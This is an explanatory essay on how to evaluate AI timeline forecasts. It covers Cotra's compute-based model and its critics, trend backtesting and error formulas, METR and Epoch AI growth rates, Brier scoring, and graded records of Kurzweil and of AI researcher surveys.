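Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute each of six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra also cited work on a type of mathematical optimization, where the time to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. An earlier study by Grace covered six other fields. Cotra didn't examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano told her it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

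She then slowed these rates, for reasons that seemed sensible. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on those narrow, well-defined problems. They could not work directly on transformative AI, because no such system existed to measure, so any gains would have to carry over from other work. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

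A halving time of 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. If Cotra had used it unchanged, the simple formula would have given about 2044, so her adjustment made the forecast around seven years later. Most of the remaining gap comes from the evidence itself. Alexander explains that later research found rates that differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already made the obvious improvements on easy tasks like AlexNet's, while the most advanced language models still had plenty of room for them. One of his readers saw a hint of this in the original study, in which Hernandez and Brown had found halving times between 25 days and six months on some harder tasks.

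Cotra tested how the date depended on her assumptions and gave readers a spreadsheet so they could change them. Her report still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. One reason, which Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research identified in 2022, is that the model used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices when it should have used a range for each. Using a fixed value for the least certain input makes a forecast's range of dates too narrow, even if the text warns that the input is uncertain.

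### What the critics got right

In his 2021 critique, Yudkowsky objected to the whole calculation. To date AGI this way, a forecaster needs to know how much compute developers will be able to afford, how much AGI would need given present knowledge, and how quickly new knowledge will reduce that need. The first is reasonably predictable because people can track chip prices and budgets. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew the other two, so a forecaster could not know the resulting date either. He noted that nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts, even though the brain runs on about that much power.

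He was right about the effect of new knowledge, since Cotra's figure for it was badly wrong. The requirement is as uncertain as it was in 2021, because people still disagree about whether anything built so far is AGI. His objection is a weaker argument against forecasting at all. When growth is fast, even a rough estimate of the requirement narrows the range of possible dates, and someone who had guessed the rate of algorithmic progress correctly would have got a useful answer from Cotra's model.

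Yudkowsky also expected some new technique to upset the calculation. Alexander wrote that no such shift had come. The nearest thing was *inference-time compute*, which arrived in 2024 and lets a system spend more calculation on a problem while answering it, but Alexander didn't think this was big enough to count. Yudkowsky replied that it was exactly what he had meant, and that he had avoided spelling it out in 2021 so as not to draw attention to the idea. His better evidence is a passage he quoted from his critique, where he had written that a small advance within existing methods would be enough if it cut costs by more than half every two years. A threefold improvement a year halves them in under eight months. Alexander later edited that part of his review.

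Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in 2021 as an upper bound on the date of AGI rather than an estimate of it. If developers will be able to afford even a wasteful way of building AGI by the middle of the century, a better method can only make it arrive sooner. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AGI coming from today's methods. Nothing that has happened since 2021 counts against the report as an upper bound, and faster algorithmic progress makes the bound more likely to hold. But the bound can't be proven wrong before 2050, and it doesn't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2045. Many readers treated the report's median as a best guess, and Karnofsky's defense doesn't support that use.

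Others in the comments on Yudkowsky's critique defended compute as the best single input, because it is easier to count than ideas and much of what new algorithms do is make more compute useful. One commenter argued that older methods stop improving after a certain amount of training while newer ones keep improving, so hardware deserves some of the credit for the newer methods' results. This view has held up well. Alexander attributes the progress since 2020 to building giant data centers. But a count of training compute leaves out the compute used at inference time.

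The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist complained instead that a long and complicated report depended on a few guesses. He thought the important one was Moore's law. If computers keep getting cheaper forever, he argued, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of computing power, however absurd, and the rest of the model hardly matters. Alexander considers this unfair because every forecast takes some background conditions for granted, and the model is still useful for turning them into a date. So far the price of compute hasn't been the weak point, so Nostalgebraist's main example was wrong. But he was right about a problem he mentioned almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image recognition. He added that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. This is a good reason to check every input that the answer depends on, not only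 the famous ones.

### Did the answer come first?

One commenter on Alexander's review questioned whether the bad input was the real cause. He suggested that social pressure may have largely settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. He described this as the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, rather than dishonesty. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2021, noting that forecasts of this type tend to give a date about thirty years away.

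Alexander replied that he had looked into this and become less suspicious. He said that only one study of algorithmic progress suited Cotra's purpose, so she had little room to choose a different value, and that nearly everything else in the report was right. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so there had always been other ways to reach an earlier date. Cotra had also said that the changes came mostly from further thought and conversation rather than from events, yet they moved her in the same direction as opinion around her. The commenter acknowledged that opinion moved most when ChatGPT came out, after she had made these changes.

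Neither argument settles whether Cotra worked backwards from the answer, but her deliberate adjustment to algorithmic progress accounts for about seven of the nearly twenty years, which limits how much that suspicion can explain. She also explained the adjustment and invited readers to change it. One commenter recalled replacing some of her values and getting a date of about 2030. A judge who has the same suspicion about any published model can find each place where the author used discretion and check whether the choices all push the date the same way.

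### A corrected model is not a confirmed one

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, which matches what many people now expect. In Crox's own account, the new growth rates alone move the date from 2040 to late 2034, and lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP alone moves it to 2032. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. The 2030 in his summary is an average over several scenarios.

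The lower requirement depends on Crox's judgment that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox estimated that those systems represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model gives the additional compute needed to go from 2.5% to 100%, and adding that gives the new requirement. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to base on evidence. If the true figure was 0.25%, the requirement is higher and the date later.

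Crox chose both changes after seeing how fast AI had improved up to 2024, so the result can't count as a successful forecast of those years. Its agreement with current opinion adds little support, because that opinion is based on the same events.

Researchers also disagree about the threefold improvement in algorithms, and the correction depends mostly on this number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how such improvements are usually measured. Researchers plot ability against training compute, introduce a better technique and see how far the curve shifts. If the new technique reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, it has a *compute efficiency gain* of three.

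This works if a technique gives the same gain at every scale, but MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the most important ones don't. Most of the innovations its researchers tested gave small gains that stayed the same at any scale. Together these came to less than a factor of ten, and to less than a tenth of the total improvement they estimated for 2025. Most of the gains in the past decade came from techniques that help more as training runs get bigger. Progress that seems to come from a steady supply of better ideas may therefore be partly a result of more compute. Multiplying the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency treats them as independent, but if spending levels off and algorithmic progress slows with it, effective compute will grow more slowly for both reasons.

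The measurements can also depend on very few systems. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, disputed a high estimate of *catch-up* progress, which is how fast developers learn to match an older system with less compute. He then agreed that one of his claims was wrong after a colleague in the discussion pointed to what happens when single systems are left out of the data. He also noticed that one small model, EXAONE 4.0, strongly influenced one of the trend lines, and said he had no idea what was going on with it.

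Estimates of progress could be too high or too low. Some improvements, such as careful tuning, suit one model and don't carry over to the next, so counting them exaggerates progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, does better than older designs at large scale and worse at small scale, so small experiments may understate progress. One reader asked Alexander whether progress on the hardest tasks would slow once researchers had made the easy improvements, as it had for AlexNet. He said he didn't have a good sense of the answer.

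Crox allowed for some of this in his most conservative scenario, where algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year. The simple formula gives about 2036 at that rate if physical compute still grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. His scenario also assumes slower compute growth and a longer tail of difficult tasks, but it gives nearly the same date because AI starts to speed up its own research in the early 2030s. Even in his central scenario, annual growth in physical compute slows from a factor of about four to two and a half by 2030, as the cost of the data centers approaches a trillion dollars.

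He did publish testable predictions. In his central scenario, AI can do at least 10% of the tasks in AI research by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. In his aggressive scenario, AI can do every economic task by the end of 2026.

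## Testing how far a trend can be extended

A forecast like Cotra's depends heavily on its growth rates, so a judge needs to know how far to trust them. One way to find out is *backtesting*, also called hindcasting. The tester picks a year in the past, hides all the later data, fits a trend to the earlier data and extends it. Comparing the extension with the hidden data gives the error one year ahead, two years ahead and so on. The tester then repeats this from every possible starting year, ideally for many technologies.

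Backtesting identifies formulas that fit past data but forecast poorly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, each with 10 to 39 years of records. One formula fitted the old data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

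Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate, because production of nearly every technology was growing exponentially, and in that case both laws give the same curve. If production growth changed, only Wright's law would predict a change in the rate of progress. The choice of technology affected the forecast error about ten times as much as the choice of law.

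*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one of these laws predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets the same date from both therefore has little more evidence than one law alone would provide.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the same approach to learn how large forecast errors should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They fitted each trend to only five yearly changes and made every forecast the data allowed. Of these 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 looked no more than twenty years ahead. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors. However, the 13 technologies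 they dropped included nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Their results therefore apply to trends that are known to have lasted, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether a trend will last.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond's simplest model is a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a shock that raises the cost one year also raises it in every later year. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, then projects the cost *t* years ahead at that rate.

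The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and if each has variance K², they add up to a variance of K²t after *t* years. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year. After *t* years the mistake is *t* times as large, and its variance is K²t²/m. Together:

> error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, so a K of 0.15 means costs stray from the trend by about 15% in a typical year.

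If the forecaster has ten yearly changes to work from, the part in brackets five years ahead is 5 for the shocks plus 2.5 for the drift. Ten years ahead, when *t* equals *m*, both terms are 10. Twenty years ahead, they are 20 and 40. In general, most of the error comes from new shocks until *t* = *m*, and from misjudging the growth rate after that.

In practice the errors are larger than this. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With five yearly changes, the expected squared error doubles. Even with this correction, the simple model predicted only about half the squared error that Farmer and Lafond observed. One reason is that shocks tend to persist, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another. Farmer and Lafond added a single number for this persistence,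 and the model matched the errors well when they set it to 0.63 for every technology. But they chose 0.63 to get that match, and the separate estimates for each technology averaged only about 0.25.

Allowing for persistence makes a large difference to the forecast for solar panel prices. When the data ended in 2013, prices had been falling by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record. The simple formula gives a chance of slightly over 1% that panels will cost more in 2030, seventeen years later, than they did in 2013. Farmer and Lafond allowed for persistence and got about 5%.

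### How long trends last

The formula assumes that the drift never changes, so it can't be used to predict when a trend will end. For that, people sometimes use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Alexander applies it to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He compares it to walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago.

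The version he uses comes to:

> chance of lasting at least s more years = years so far ÷ (years so far + s)

Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, seven years before he wrote. The chance of another seven years is therefore 7/14, or 50%, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. (He says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven is the median. With this formula the average is infinite.)

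When a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, the rule of thumb gives the trend a better-than-even chance of having ended. Past the same point in the error formula, uncertainty about the growth rate exceeds the yearly noise. Neither result follows from the other, so the match doesn't confirm either, but each is a reason to be wary of extending six years of data by more than six years.

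Alexander recommends the rule only for people who don't know what is driving a trend. An engineer would not have needed it, because an engineer could have worked out that ramjets, the last type of engine to set airspeed records, would reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. Alexander also criticizes people who assume that a trend is about to level off because every trend must eventually. For example, official forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would flatten, but solar power kept growing at the same rate.

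### OpenAI's compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) describes a trend that soon ended. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Its main chart shows a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

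In May 2024 Epoch AI put the growth in training compute since 2010 at four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, someone who had extended OpenAI's trend for six years would have been too high by:

> (11.5 ÷ 4.5)^6 ≈ 280

The miss is a factor of about 150 if compute actually grew fivefold a year, but about 560 if it grew fourfold.

The trend broke almost immediately. By OpenAI's estimate, AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10^23. GPT-3, released about three years later in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. On OpenAI's trend, training compute would have grown about 1,500-fold in three years. OpenAI's chart had ended on an exceptionally large run. Over a short period, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the first and last points, and in Farmer and Lafond's method it depends only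 on those two.

OpenAI itself had warned that cost would eventually limit the use of more chips, that physics would limit their efficiency, and that past trends could not show how long this one would last. But it thought the trend could continue for several more years. It considered absolute limits far away because the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

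OpenAI's own figures support Carey, as anyone could have calculated in 2018. If a dollar bought 1.35 times as much compute each year, the hardware for the largest run would have cost about 8.5 times as much each year. Starting from $5 million, the cost would have reached the full trillion dollars in under six years, by early 2024.

The error formula also gives a reason for caution. Farmer and Lafond found that faster trends are noisier and fitted two curves to the relationship. Extended to growth of 11.5 times a year, one curve gives a K of about 1.0 and the other about 1.9. For a trend estimated from six yearly changes and extended six years ahead, the typical error is then a factor of about 30 on the first curve and about 650 on the second, so missing by a factor of 280 would not be extraordinary. Applying the formula here is a stretch, though, because Farmer and Lafond were measuring costs,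 and their fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of only about 2.3 a year.

A long record would not have helped a forecaster in 2012 predict the coming change in trend. OpenAI later added data going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. After 53 years of that growth, the rule of thumb would have given a 2% chance of a change within the next year. The trend changed because researchers learned to use many chips at once and became willing to pay for them.

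Epoch AI's slower trend has lasted better. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. This agrees with the range Epoch AI recommended in 2024 as a starting point for forecasts, but the two periods overlap, so the agreement is only a partial test.

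### METR's time horizons

Extending METR's trend gave a forecast that was too low. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of AI systems, at a 50% success rate, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year, had a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have given four hours by May 2026. That month, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the extrapolation was too low by a factor of at least four after fourteen months. With the same rough estimates of K as before, that error is between one and two standard deviations, which is within the range to expect from such a short record.

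The growth rate depends heavily on the year the fit starts. In January METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which used more tasks and generally lowered the estimates for older systems and raised those for recent ones. The table shows its doubling times for three starting years and projects each trend forward from a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

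| Fit begins | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |

A later starting year captures a recent acceleration sooner, but it leaves fewer systems to fit, so any one of them can greatly affect the result. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. Developers can expand a small part of their compute very quickly, but once it becomes a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total.

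METR's tasks can't yet show whether that slowdown has happened. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. An apparent plateau at 16 hours might only reflect a shortage of harder tasks, and a jump to 40 hours could depend on results from a handful of tasks.

Changing the test affects the date less than changing the starting year does. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, a difference of about three months if time horizons double every 131 days. In March, METR (2026) examined the statistical model behind the estimates, which used about 230 tasks from about 80 families. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% time horizons by 10 to 15%, or about a month's progress at the same rate. That month METR also corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered some recent estimates by up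 to 20%.

The choice of curve can have a much larger effect. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. An S-shaped curve looks like an exponential at first, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. Alexander describes a team at the Wharton business school that fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted that progress would soon flatten. The next model released exceeded their forecast.

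### Choosing a start date, a measure and a limit

A judge should try several start dates before accepting a growth rate. When Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute, the results changed little whether the data started in 2017, 2018 or 2019, or covered the 5, 10 or 15 largest systems. That makes the compute trend a steadier basis for a forecast than METR's. The rule of thumb also depends on the start date. By that rule, at the time of Alexander's essay, a trend that began in 2010 had an 11% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% for one that began in 2019 and 50% for one that began in 2024.

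The choice of measure can change even the shape of the trend. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Neither measures a whole job. METR's tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results a computer can check. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automated checks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its index.

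Even hardware has more than one growth rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. A forecast that depends on how many AI workers developers can run should use the first figure, and a forecast about training should use the growth of training compute. The judge should choose the measure closest to the predicted event before seeing what date it gives.

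Money is the most obvious limit. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and the performance of a dollar's worth of chips grows about 1.5-fold. Together these account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute, and most of it comes from spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that cost had grown more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Starting from about $400 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025, a single run would cost a trillion dollars by 2031 at the faster rate and by about 2034 at the slower one. Epoch AI says the whole industry's capital spending is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

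The supply of chips also limits how far the trend can be extended. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have outpaced this growth by taking a larger share of the supply. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Once a few companies hold most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production.

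Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because hardware and methods improve in the meantime. Runs should reach that length around 2027. If developers don't compensate with more chips, growth in training compute will drop from five times a year to about 3.6.

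The table shows how long it takes to gain three orders of magnitude in training compute at each of these rates.

| Growth per year | Basis | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5x | OpenAI's trend, 2012 to 2018 | 2.8 |
| 5x | Epoch AI's trend since 2020 | 4.3 |
| 3.6x | The same trend without longer training runs | 5.4 |
| 2.5x | Growth in new AI chips since 2024 | 7.5 |
| 1.4x | OpenAI's trend, 1959 to 2012 | 20 |

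A forecaster can use different growth rates for different periods. If training compute grows five times a year for two more years and then slows to the pace of chip production, the thousandfold increase takes about six years. If the count starts in late 2026, the slowdown moves the date from early 2031 to late 2032.

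## Scoring forecasts against what others expected

A hit rate means little until the judge knows how hard the predictions were, and the best way to find out is to compare them with a baseline forecast. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets about the future, but Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a group of futurists in 2022, explains that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make a rash claim and then bets against it. Someone can win that way for decades without ever predicting a big change. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov got only about half of his long-range predictions right, but they were often detailed and surprising.

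### Baselines and the Brier score

The crudest baseline is that nothing will change. A slightly better one is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened so far:

> chance next time = (times it happened + 1) ÷ (times it could have happened + 2)

One simple forecasting rule gives an event that has not happened in any of the past ten years a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of happening next year. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander describes a test of this rule against Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users who have been right before. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on the test's scale across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. Alexander calls the AI margin about half as big, but it is 70% as big. AI may be unusually hard to forecast,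 or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

When forecasters give probabilities, a judge can use the *Brier score*:

> Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

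A survey that the website AI Digest ran about 2025 provides a real example. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its AI systems in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for systems acting on their own. Epoch AI's analysis of the survey records that all three happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, so it doesn't count.) The score is:

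> ((0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) ÷ 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%, a hit rate of 67%, yet the group scored slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time, because the one miss hurt its score more than the two hesitant hits helped. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but a forecaster can also have a good hit rate and a poor score over three hundred questions.

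To give partial credit for a date that hasn't come yet, a judge can turn the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each year, and score the years that have passed. For example, in 2022 a group of *superforecasters*, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, under its own definition. If both had been forecasting the same event, their scores for 2030 would be:

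| | Superforecasters (1%) | Samotsvety (31%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2030 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| AGI by 2030 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Each year without AGI slightly improves the skeptics' score, but its arrival would lower their score far more. Until then, the forecasters who gave the latest dates, including anyone who said "never", will always be ahead. A judge should therefore treat early results as provisional and look for other evidence. Alexander suggests checking how well the same people forecast nearer events, whether their forecasts agree with one another, and how much their dates move.

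### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, measures of information technology, such as the computing power a dollar buys, keep growing exponentially even as one technology replaces another. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

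Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", which together make up 86%. He called 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 12 "essentially correct" predictions had not come true by the end of 2009, but he thought they were only a few years away and said the book had dated its predictions by decade.

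Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, ran a more independent test and reported it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the same predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers graded statements as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The nine gave 531 grades in total, and one of them graded all 172 statements. A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, graded more harshly but did not get the statements in random order.

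In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 grades to 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports much worse results, with 52% of the grades plainly "false". All the volunteers agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. These were about virtual reality or simulated touch, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images.

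Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found only 7% of them accurate.

| Grader | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
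| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

Vague wording accounts for much of the difference. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and wear iPods on their sleeves, but most readers would have expected computers built into the clothes. He also claims success for displays that project images onto the eye, because a few existed and he never said they would be common. One of Armstrong's readers noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a thing "common" once anyone can buy it.

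The score also depends on how the grader divides the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that local roads would change little. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put his success rate at 10 to 20%.

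None of these graders had a baseline. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the 2020 volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. The prediction with the best average grade was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong thought even a score of 30% was much better than chance because the predictions were so specific, but when readers asked what chance would have scored, nobody had a figure. One reader proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then comparing the results ten years later. Another remembered writing in the margins of the 1999 book, while in high school, whether each prediction seemed right.

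The assessments mostly test what Kurzweil thought cheap computing would lead to, and he was better at predicting the computing. His updated charts show computing per dollar still growing exponentially up to 2008. He also expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. But he often assumed that growth would speed up, or that other fields would grow like computing. Luu points to his 2001 claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Even for computers, Kurzweil expected the growth rate to keep rising, although chip engineers at the time widely expected a recent burst of progress to end.

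His best-known forecast, human-level AI in 2029, is not due yet, so none of these percentages include it. They are still a reason to expect that date to be too early. One reader of the 2019 results gave a 15% chance that Kurzweil's dates are ten years too soon and a 25% chance that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Correcting his 2005 forecast for the first error would move human-level AI to 2039, and correcting it for the second would move it to 2053. But another reader thought Kurzweil's software predictions had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. Several of the software predictions, including real-time captions and translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only shortly before 2019.

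### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers are an obvious group to compare the extrapolators with. In 2016 Grace surveyed 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences. She asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and was at first astonished by their accuracy. The researchers had predicted that AI would write high-school history essays in 2023, the year he thought it managed to. By his count their dates were too late for six milestones and too early for another six. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still hadn't beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

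Alexander's grades are open to argument. He counts transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from video as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey, but not when he grades the next survey. If the second grading is right, AI reached only four of the milestones earlier than the 2016 group expected.

Grace asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the researchers did badly. AI reached nine of the milestones sooner than they expected and none later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

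Some of the researchers' forecasts were already out of date when they made them. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading players in 2019, yet the median forecast in 2022 for AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. AI could already write simple sorting programs and group unfamiliar objects into classes by 2021, but the researchers didn't expect either until 2025. Being asked about something that had already happened may have made them doubt that they had understood the question. But three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five other milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

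Alexander thinks many survey respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. It wouldn't have moved at all if respondents had forecast fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same distance from the present. Choosing reasonable-sounding numbers happened to give accurate dates in 2016, but by 2022 it gave dates that were much too late. The order in which the 2022 group expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

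The headline dates are just as doubtful. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When Grace asked instead about machines that do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the median was 2138. In the 2023 survey the answers to the two questions were still 69 years apart. Kurzweil's date, 2029, is 32 years earlier than the 2016 answer to the first question but only 18 years earlier than the 2023 answer. The researchers' median has moved toward his date, which makes his forecast look less eccentric but doesn't show that it is right.

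### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters did no better than the researchers at predicting the next few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could revise their forecasts until October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar reports the results for AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the institute.

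The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. The definition was well short of AI that can do every job. It required a single system that could pass as human in a two-hour test by a skeptical questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn a particular old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

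Both groups gave low odds to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July of that year. One result isn't enough to show that people are poorly calibrated, but it is consistent with the 2022 survey, whose respondents also expected much slower progress than occurred.

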